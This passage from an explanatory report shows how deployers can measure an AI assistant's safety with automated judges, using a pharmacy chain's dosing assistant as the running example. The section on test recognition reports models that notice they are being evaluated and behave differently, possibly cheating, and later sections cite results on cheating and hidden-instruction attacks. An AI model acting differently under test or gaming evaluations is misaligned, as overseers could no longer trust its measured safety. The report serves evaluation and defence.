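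The pharmacy chain must similarly decide whether an answer counts as a failure if it states a wrong dose and then tells the customer to check the leaflet. If 40 of the 90 failures among its 2,000 answers are of this kind, the failure rate is 4.5 per cent when they count as failures and 2.5 per cent when they don't. If the chain can't decide, it should report both figures.

### Tuning the assistant to the score

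*Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Ulurmak and Kurban apply a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who distinguish four ways in which this happens. At the pharmacy they might look like this:

- **Regressional:** the engineers choose the version with the best score, which is partly the version that was luckiest in the test.
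- **Extremal:** the score tracks harm well among ordinary assistants, but not for one that engineers have tuned far beyond them.
- **Causal:** good answers often mention the leaflet, so the engineers add "check the leaflet" to every answer. The judge passes more answers, but the doses are no better.
- **Adversarial:** a supplier finds out which judge the chain uses and trains its product to please that judge.

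Ulurmak and Kurban caution that a suspicious result alone doesn't show which of these has occurred, because each needs its own evidence.

The regressional kind can be calculated. Suppose the engineers test ten versions that all fail on 4.5 per cent of questions, using 2,000 answers for each. Random error in the flagged rate has a standard deviation of about 0.53 points, and the lowest of ten results is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. The best-scoring version will therefore have a flagged rate of about 5.2 per cent, which the chain converts into a failure rate of 3.3 per cent, an apparent improvement of 1.2 points that is due entirely to chance.

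When the versions really do differ, part of the gain is genuine. If both the real differences and the errors follow a bell curve, then

expected real gain = measured gain × variance of real differences / (variance of real differences + variance of errors)

If the versions' true flagged rates have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the fraction is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.28), or about 0.47. A version that scores 1 point better than average is really about half a point better. The chain can remove this exaggeration by testing the winner again on fresh answers.

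Fresh answers don't help if the judge keeps missing the same kind of failure. Of the 90 failures among the pharmacy's 2,000 answers, the judge flags 63 and misses 27. Suppose the engineers eliminate two-thirds of the kind it flags, leaving 21, but never see the other 27. The assistant now has 48 failures, or 2.4 per cent. The judge's sensitivity has fallen from 0.70 to 0.44 because most of the failures it could detect are gone. The chain applies the old correction to the new flagged rate of 4.0 per cent and gets a failure rate of 1.5 per cent. The assistant is much safer than it was, but this estimate is below the limit while the true rate is still above it.

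In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when this kind of optimisation continues. Their paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, concerns reward models, which predict how people would rate a response. They let one large reward model stand in for human opinion and trained smaller ones to imitate it. Then they optimised a language model's responses for the small models' ratings. Those ratings kept improving, while the large model's ratings improved at first and then declined. When they optimised by generating many responses and keeping the best, the large model's rating followed

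rating = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the optimised responses have moved from the original model's, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The rating peaks at d = α/2β, and optimisation beyond that point makes the responses worse. Larger reward models delayed the decline. The experiment used a model in place of people, so the rise and fall in the rating is a more reliable guide to practice than the exact figures.

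In 2021 Johannes Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind greatly reduced language models' toxicity scores, as measured by Perspective, partly by filtering the training data. But the models became worse at handling text about marginalised groups or in their dialects, and human raters often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that remained. Such disagreement is to be expected when real failures become rare.

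Hartmann and colleagues describe how Perspective's faults could go unnoticed. Jigsaw's own early tests showed that it rated harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. Developers who used it to filter training data removed such text, and researchers then used the same service to grade the resulting models. A model would get a good score for having learned to avoid the subject. The remedy is to evaluate a system with a scorer that was not used to build it.

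Light tuning doesn't always do measurable damage. Zhang and Yang had 40 proposals revised over six rounds in response to a judge's scores, with no memory carried over between calls. They found no sign that the final scores were inflated compared with fresh ones. The experiment was large enough to rule out only moderate or large effects, and it did not cover long-term learning from a judge. A few rounds of revision are therefore less worrying than training against the judge, but the chain should still check the result with labels that the engineers haven't seen.

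### When the system recognises a test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in the test. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported that a model's reasoning about being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent in an experimental run. Such figures cover only what the model writes in its reasoning, so they would miss any cases where it recognised a test without mentioning it. The model might also mention a test without changing its behaviour.

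If the assistant recognises a share r of the test questions, then

measured failure rate = r × failure rate when it recognises a test + (1 − r) × failure rate otherwise

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant recognises 20.6 per cent of the test questions and never fails on those. A real failure rate of 4.5 per cent would then look like 3.6 per cent. The assistant would appear to meet the 2 per cent limit if it recognised 56 per cent of the questions, which is plausible if an engineer wrote them all in complete sentences with correctly spelt drug names.

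The error can make the system look either safer or less safe. In the OpenAI comparison described earlier, models that often reasoned about tests looked worse in them than in real use. A model might also recognise a test and look for a way to cheat. The chain therefore can't correct for test recognition by adding a fixed margin.

The best remedy is to test on real conversations, or on replays as hard to recognise as Williams and colleagues' best imitations of coding sessions. The chain can also rewrite a few dozen of its test questions in customers' style, including spelling mistakes, and see whether the failure rate changes. If it does, the original questions are a poor guide to failures on the website, even if the wording alone caused the change.

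### A maintenance procedure

**Rescoring an anchor set**, a fixed collection of saved answers with human labels, can show when the judge has changed. The answers and labels stay the same, so if the scores change by more than they do between repeat runs, the judge has changed. The pharmacy can use its calibration set of 100 failing and 1,000 acceptable answers, which takes no pharmacist time to rescore. It should do this after every known change to the judge, and once a month in case the provider changes the judge without notice.

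Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested anchor sets on simulated streams of 1,200 answers. Partway through each stream, he replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 anchors, and one anchor rescored for every five new answers, his method detected the replacement in all 60 runs. With 50 anchors, rescored a quarter as often, it did so in only 4. On a second data set, of summaries, it detected the replacement in 50 runs with the larger anchor set and 4 with the smaller.

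A weak anchor check can lead people to attribute a change in scores to the wrong cause. In another of Li's tests, the judge became much harsher while the product stayed the same. With the smaller and slower anchor set, the monitoring system wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs, because the product's scores set off an alarm before the anchors did. With the larger set, it never made this mistake on the same data.

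The pharmacy needs many anchors for a similar reason. Suppose a new judge wrongly flags 35 acceptable anchors that the old one passed, and passes 15 acceptable ones that the old one flagged. With 1,000 anchors, that is a net rise of 20 false alarms, nearly three times the standard error of about 7. With 200 anchors, the same change would add about 7 false alarms and remove about 3, which could easily be chance.

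Checking continuously creates another problem. Li ran an ordinary statistical test at the 5 per cent level after every new anchor score, and it raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of the streams in which nothing had changed. His own method works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each anchor by

1 + λ × (usual gap between judge and human label − current gap)

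where λ is the size of the bet. This version bets that the judge has become harsher, and a second one with the sign reversed bets that it has become more lenient. If the judge hasn't changed, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone looks. A chain that rescores its whole anchor set once a month can manage without this.

Anchors can't reveal a change in the assistant or its users. If the definition of harm changes, they are misleading until somebody relabels them. They can also understate a change in the judge. Zhang and Yang found that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 placed 12.5 per cent of 48 anchors on opposite sides of the cut-off, but 33 per cent of a larger pool of proposals. Anchors therefore need to resemble the answers that the judge currently scores.

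A deployer can detect drift by labelling fresh answers from live traffic. Suppose the chain has released an improved assistant that fails on 1 per cent of questions. Each month the pharmacists label 300 random live answers and raise an alarm if they find seven or more failures. If the failure rate hasn't changed, they will have a false alarm about once in two and a half years. If it jumps to 4.5 per cent, they have a 98 per cent chance of noticing in the first month. If it rises only to the 2 per cent limit, the chance is about 39 per cent. Pooling three months' labels, with an alarm at 15 or more failures, raises that chance to about 80 per cent.

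This is the only check that measures the live failure rate directly, so it detects drift from most causes but doesn't identify the cause. It will miss very rare failures and any mistake the pharmacists overlook. It also can't detect when customers stop checking the leaflet, which makes a wrong answer more likely to injure them.

**Deployers should keep a second judge out of tuning.** The engineers should never see its verdicts on individual answers or use it to choose between versions. If the first judge's flagged rate falls by 2 points after a round of tuning and the second judge's stays the same, the engineers have probably tuned the assistant to the first judge.

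A second judge helps less when it misses the same failures as the first. If each judge independently misses 30 per cent of failures, only 9 per cent get past both, but if they have the same blind spots, the figure could be close to 30. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that judges' errors overlap a great deal when they choose the better of two responses. Asking one small model five times and taking the majority verdict raised its accuracy only from 46.3 to 48.2 per cent. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. For doses, a simple program that extracts the number of tablets and compares it with the leaflet will probably share fewer errors with the first judge than another language model would.

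**Incident reports can reveal harm that the score misses.** When a customer reports an injury or a near miss, the chain should find the conversation and check whether the judge passed the answer. A single case can reveal a kind of failure nobody had listed. The absence of reports is much weaker evidence. If the assistant injured one customer a month on average and the chain heard about one injury in five, there would still be a 45 per cent chance of no reports in four months. Reports also arrive late, and publicity can increase them without any increase in harm.

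The chain should write down its triggers for action before release, because managers who decide case by case will find reasons to ignore an inconvenient change. Zhang and Yang propose three triggers for judges that give grades. Users should reject a new judge if more than half its scores have the same value or it barely separates good anchors from bad ones. They should rescore old material, or keep the old judge, if switching judges changes the ranking more than scoring everything twice with the same judge does. They should recalibrate if more than 10 per cent of the anchors cross the pass-fail line. Zhang and Yang chose these thresholds by convention after seeing some of the data, so a deployer should treat them as a starting point.

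A limit of 10 per cent would be far too loose for the pharmacy, whose entire flagged rate is smaller than that. Its own rules might be:

1. If the judge, its instructions or its provider changes, rescore the anchors before reporting another corrected rate.
2. If the number of acceptable anchors that the judge flags changes by 10 or more, measure its sensitivity and specificity again. Ten anchors are one point of specificity, which moved the 4.5 per cent estimate by about 1.5 points.
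3. If the assistant's model, instructions, filter or tools change, label 300 of the new version's answers.
4. If a leaflet or the definition of a failure changes, relabel the affected anchors and update the judge's instructions.
5. If the pharmacists find seven failures in a month's 300 labels, or 15 in three months' 900, look for the cause and reconsider whether the assistant should stay online.
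6. If the two judges' flagged rates move apart by 2 points, label a sample of the answers on which they disagree.
7. If the judge passed an answer that led to an injury, search for similar answers and measure the judge's sensitivity to that kind of failure.

After any of these triggers, the chain should stop using the old correction until the work is done. In the meantime, it can estimate the failure rate from the pharmacists' random labels alone, which don't depend on the judge.

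## Judging a score that someone else computed

Deployers often receive a safety score without the responses behind it. Suppose a supplier offers the pharmacy chain a ready-made assistant and reports that an automated judge flagged 3 per cent of the assistant's answers on a medical safety test. The supplier shares neither the answers nor the judge's error rates. The chain can't correct the score, but it can work out how misleading the score might be.

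### What a bare percentage allows

The chain guesses from published tests of other judges that this one has a specificity between 0.97 and 1 and a sensitivity between 0.60 and 0.95. It puts the extremes into the Rogan-Gladen formula. If the judge wrongly flags 3 per cent of acceptable answers, false alarms can account for every flag, and the failure rate is zero. If the judge flags no acceptable answers but catches only 60 per cent of failures, the failure rate is 3 / 0.60, or 5 per cent. The chain tolerates 2 per cent, so it can't tell from the score whether the assistant is good enough.

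The table shows how the range would narrow if the supplier disclosed more about the judge. The flagged rate is 3 per cent throughout, and the figures do not account for sampling error.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Failure rate on the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 to 0.95 | 0.97 to 1 | 0 to 5.0% |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.97 to 1 | 0 to 3.3% |
| 0.60 to 0.95 | 0.99 to 1 | 2.1 to 5.0% |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.99 to 1 | 2.1 to 3.3% |

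Evidence of high specificity would settle the question against the supplier, because a judge that rarely raises false alarms is mostly flagging real failures. Under the chain's original guesses, a flagged rate below 1.2 per cent would put the failure rate under 2 per cent even with the least sensitive judge, while one above 4.8 per cent would put it over 2 per cent even with the most false alarms. A flagged rate between 1.2 and 4.8 per cent would be inconclusive.

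The guesses can also be wrong. The weakest judge in Gao's comparison flagged 3 per cent of a set of responses, although human annotators had judged 45 per cent of the same set harmful.

The supplier's 3 per cent could come from 3 flags among 100 answers or 300 among 10,000. The 95 per cent interval for the flagged rate is 0.6 to 8.5 per cent in the first case and 2.7 to 3.4 per cent in the second. The rate on dose questions may also be much higher than the overall figure, as it was in the ready-made medical test described earlier.

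### How published scores are built

A deployer gets the most information when it can run someone else's judge on its own system's answers, as it can in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications. Foundry's evaluators for violence, sexual content, self-harm and hate grade each answer from 0 to 7, and by default an answer passes at 3 or below. Others, such as those for copyrighted text and insecure code, only pass or fail an answer. Foundry then reports a "defect rate", which is another name for a flagged rate. The deployer chooses the prompts, can move the cut-off and gets a verdict on every answer, so it can have people label a sample and measure the judge's errors. It will need to do this itself because Microsoft's guide to the evaluators doesn't give their sensitivity or specificity.

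None of the listed evaluators checks doses against a package leaflet. The self-harm scale measures how a text treats self-harm, so a calm answer that recommends twelve tablets for a headache would presumably score 0. The pharmacy could get a defect rate of zero without learning anything about its main scenario. The default cut-off won't suit everyone either, since it passes mildly graphic sexual content, which the maker of a homework helper for children would want to flag.

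A letter grade is harder to use than a percentage. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, launched RiskRubric in August 2025 to grade models from A to F. *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) describes more than 1,000 reliability prompts and 200 adversarial prompts per model. The overall grade combines six sub-grades for transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation, so a well-documented model from a respected company can gain marks for things that don't affect its answers. The reliability tests measure how much a model's output varies, so a model that recommends the same excessive dose every time could still score well on them.

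The number of prompts also limits what a good grade can show. If RiskRubric divided 200 adversarial prompts equally among security, privacy and safety, a model that failed none of the safety prompts could still fail up to about 4.4 per cent of similar prompts. Sima promised detailed test logs later, and a buyer would need those more than the grade.

Grading each hazard separately avoids some of this mixing. Version 1.0 of AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades systems by hazard category and uses a model as the evaluator, according to *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026). A buyer would still need to know the rate behind each grade and the evaluator's errors. Gautam and colleagues add that benchmarks of this type are usually written for English first and fixed at release.

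In Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, according to iAfrica, attackers who hid instructions in the material a model was reading succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 per cent of the time against NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Because real attacks differ in quality, a buyer can't convert these figures into a success rate per attack. The conversion would give about 0.15 and 17 per cent, but only if every attack had the same independent chance of success. The figures also don't show what a hundred attacks would achieve.

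The tracker's cheating test has 25 scenarios, and iAfrica reports the lowest rate as 0.8 per cent, for GPT-6.2 Astra. If each scenario were run once and scored pass or fail, the lowest rate above zero would be 4 per cent, so Gray Swan presumably ran each scenario several times. Repeated runs show how consistently a model behaves in those scenarios but show little about how it behaves in others. Gray Swan's launch announcement (2026) gives the lowest rate as 0.7 per cent and names a different set of models. The difference in rates is trivial, but it is a reason to record the model version and date with any figure copied from a live leaderboard.

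Gray Swan funds its own public evaluations, keeps editorial control and has a policy on conflicts of interest. It also does private evaluations for AI developers, and it made 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with NVIDIA, whose models it scores. An NVIDIA model came last on hidden instructions, which is some evidence against favouritism.

Familiarity with the tests may be a bigger concern. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that Gray Swan designed a large contest on such attacks with government institutes and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Developers who helped design a contest may be better prepared for similar attacks than for the ones a deployer will face.

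A leaderboard can show buyers what it tests without publishing every prompt. Scale AI's *Fortress* has 1,010 prompts designed to draw out dangerous information. Scale AI publishes 500 of them, so a buyer can see what the score covers while developers can't train on the rest. Each dangerous prompt is paired with a harmless one, and needless refusals are reported as a separate score. The Artificial Analysis Safety Index also tests both harmful and legitimate requests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). A pharmacy that counts harm from refusals should prefer scores that cover both kinds of request, although neither of these covers medicine doses specifically.

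### Comparing systems without a labelled benchmark

Missing information about the judge matters less when comparing two assistants. Suppose the same judge flags 3 per cent of one assistant's answers and 6 per cent of the other's on the same test, and makes errors at the same rates on both. The false alarms then largely cancel out, and under the ranges above, the true failure rates differ by 3.2 to 5.3 percentage points. The chain would know which assistant did better, but not whether that assistant was good enough.

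Gautam and colleagues built a tool, SimpleAudit, for organisations in this position. Their example is a Norwegian public agency that has to choose between language models when nobody has made a labelled safety benchmark for public services in Norwegian. The tool works as follows:

1. The organisation writes a set of scenarios that worry it.
2. An *auditor*, a language model playing the user, probes the system under test for a fixed number of turns.
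3. A judge reads each conversation and grades it from 0 (a critical failure) to 4.
4. The tool averages the grades and rescales them, so that 100 is the safest possible score.
5. It repeats the whole process, usually ten times.

With sᵢ for the grade on scenario i and N scenarios,

score = 100 / (4N) × Σ sᵢ

SimpleAudit also reports the *critical rate*, the share of scenarios graded 0, because a good average can hide severe failures. All the models can run on the organisation's own computers, which would suit a pharmacy that can't send customers' health questions elsewhere.

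Gautam and colleagues had no human labels, so they couldn't measure the judge's errors. Instead, they tested whether the scores respond to a known difference in safety, depend mainly on the system under test, and stay stable when repeated. They used eight Norwegian scenarios and models from the Qwen3.5 family.

To create a known difference, they compared ordinary models with copies altered to remove their tendency to refuse. With the more reliable judges and auditors, a random run of the ordinary model outscored a random run of the altered copy 89 to 100 per cent of the time. That was an easy test, because two products on a buyer's shortlist probably differ much less than an ordinary model and its altered copy.

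The system under test influenced the scores more than the auditor or the judge did. Partial η², a factor's share of the variation that remains after removing the other factors' effects, was 0.52 for the system, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. Anyone who changes the auditor or judge should therefore expect different scores.

The evidence on stability is weaker than it looks. For ordinary models, a single run was typically 8.3 points from the ten-run average, and an average of nine of those runs was only 0.9 points from it. The second figure follows from the first, because leaving out one of ten runs always moves the average by a ninth of that run's distance from it. If the runs follow a bell curve, a ten-run average is typically nearly 3 points from the average over unlimited runs.

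The choice of judge matters most for serious failures. Gautam and colleagues used GPT-5 as the reference, so their figures measure agreement with GPT-5 rather than accuracy. They counted how often smaller judges gave a pass or a mild grade to conversations that GPT-5 had placed in the two most serious grades. The smallest judge did so 44 per cent of the time, and the two largest local judges about 10 per cent. GPT-5 disagreed with itself in this way 4 per cent of the time.

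The auditor has to suit the systems it tests. When GPT-5 played the user, it pushed all the ordinary models' scores so low that the differences between them almost disappeared. In Simula's *Testing AI safety when no benchmarks exist*, one of the researchers calls this a "Goldilocks problem", because an auditor that is too weak misses the failures.

### The Norwegian comparison

Gautam and colleagues then compared Borealis, a Norwegian model, with Google's Gemma 3 at four sizes, using 36 scenarios and ten runs. A Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters served as both auditor and judge. Gemma's scores in the table were calculated from the published differences.

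| Size (billions of parameters) | Borealis score | Gemma 3 score | Borealis critical rate minus Gemma's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 3.8 | −2.5 points |
| 4 | 27.9 | 13.7 | −23.9 points |
| 12 | 42.3 | 35.3 | −4.7 points |
| 27 | 43.7 | 37.7 | −7.5 points |

Borealis did better at every size, though its lead at the smallest size could easily be chance. At the largest size, single runs of Borealis had a standard deviation of 5 points. If Gemma's runs varied about as much, a 6-point lead over ten runs is nearly three standard errors. That calculation covers only variation between runs, and a different set of 36 scenarios might have produced a different lead.

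The result also depended on the subject. At 4 billion parameters, Borealis led Gemma by 24 points on healthcare and 15 on public services. On the scenarios about language, the two models scored about the same, but Borealis's critical rate was 2.5 to 3.8 points higher than Gemma's at three of the four sizes. An agency concerned mainly with those scenarios might reasonably prefer Gemma.

Neither model's score is an estimate of risk. The largest Borealis's critical rate of 15.3 per cent doesn't mean that 15 per cent of residents would get a dangerous answer, because the scenarios cover situations that worry the agency, whether or not they are common, and the auditor is trying to provoke a failure. A stronger auditor would have produced lower scores for the same models. Gautam and colleagues therefore present the results for experts to review, not as clearance to deploy.

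A pharmacy chain could try to anchor such scores by auditing its existing assistant, which it has found fails on 4.5 per cent of real questions. A candidate that scored higher would probably fail less often. But nobody knows how many points on this scale correspond to one percentage point of failures, so the chain couldn't tell whether the candidate's failure rate was below 2 per cent.

Gautam and colleagues also ran the same checks on Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, and at least one of its 38 default measures passed. Petri leaves users to decide which measures count and how to combine them. This flexibility is useful for finding unexpected behaviour, but a supplier could choose the most flattering combination after seeing the results.

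### What developers' reports leave out

A supplier that builds on a large developer's model may pass on that developer's safety report. Critics complain that developers seldom explain in these reports why the results imply that a model is safe. In 2025 OpenAI stated that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, but not which test result would have shown that they had this ability. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached a dangerous level in this area, but published its scores on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison.

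Test conditions can matter as much as the missing explanation. Google DeepMind's model first scored about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills when it had one attempt per task. When the company recalculated the result to allow several attempts, the score was about 0.72. A reader who saw only the first score would have badly underestimated the model.

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulators should require developers to list and justify the assumptions behind their tests. When developers test for dangerous capabilities, they assume, among other things, that they have thought of all the relevant threats, that the test tasks are good proxies for the dangerous ones, and that the testers got the model to do its best. Failure on a proxy task is evidence of safety only if doing the dangerous task requires being able to do the proxy. For example, a model might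 fail a test of designing a weapon from scratch but still help someone follow a published design. Barnett and Thiergart argue that unless developers can justify these assumptions, nobody should draw conclusions beyond the specific tests.

A developer might reply that high scores overstate the danger because the tests require little long-term memory or learning on the job. That may be a good reason to tolerate a high score, but a developer who relies on it should state it in the report, along with the result that would change its mind. A developer might also object that full disclosure could help attackers. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this limits what can be published, but outside experts could still review the confidential details.

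METR published outside reviews of Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk in October 2025 and March 2026. These reviews address the criticism for only one developer and one kind of risk, which a pharmacy's assistant is unlikely to pose.

Barnett and Thiergart go further and would halt development when a developer can't justify its assumptions. They concede that many of these assumptions can't currently be justified, so their rule might stop most frontier development. A deployer doesn't have to take a position on that rule. It can use their list of assumptions to decide what a report supports, and test the rest itself.

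Even a willing outside tester can set up a test badly. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that when the two companies tested each other's models, Anthropic acknowledged that its set-up might have disadvantaged OpenAI's models, especially on tasks with external tools. A small supplier testing a competitor's product has less expertise and more reason to leave such a disadvantage uncorrected.

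### What to request

The pharmacy should send its supplier a written list of requests before negotiating a price. The right-hand column shows what the chain can't establish if the supplier leaves an item out.

| Request | What the chain can't establish without it |
|---|---|
| The written definition of a failure | Whether the score concerns wrong doses at all |
| The prompts, or the number of each type and a sample | How often the assistant would fail on the chain's own mix of questions |
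| Separate results for each harm, including needless refusals | Whether a good result on one harm hides a bad one on another |
| The judge's name, version, instructions and cut-off | Whether two scores are comparable, and whether a later change comes from the product or the judge |
| The judge's sensitivity and specificity for each kind of failure | The failure rate, except within a wide range |
| The responses, with the judge's labels and any human labels | Whether those error rates are right, and whether the labellers shared the chain's idea of a failure |
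| The number of prompts, the attempts per prompt and an interval | Whether the result could be luck, and whether it describes one attempt or many |
| The model version, standing instructions, filters, tools and test date | Whether the score applies to the product on sale |
| The number of versions and tests tried, and who paid for them | Whether the supplier picked its best result |

If the supplier will agree to only one request, the chain should ask for the responses with the judge's labels. Its pharmacists can then label a sample and estimate the judge's errors. If the supplier refuses everything, the chain can ask for trial access and run its hand check of 149 answers on randomly chosen customer questions. If the pharmacists found no failures, that would be better evidence than the supplier's score that the assistant meets the chain's 2 per cent limit.
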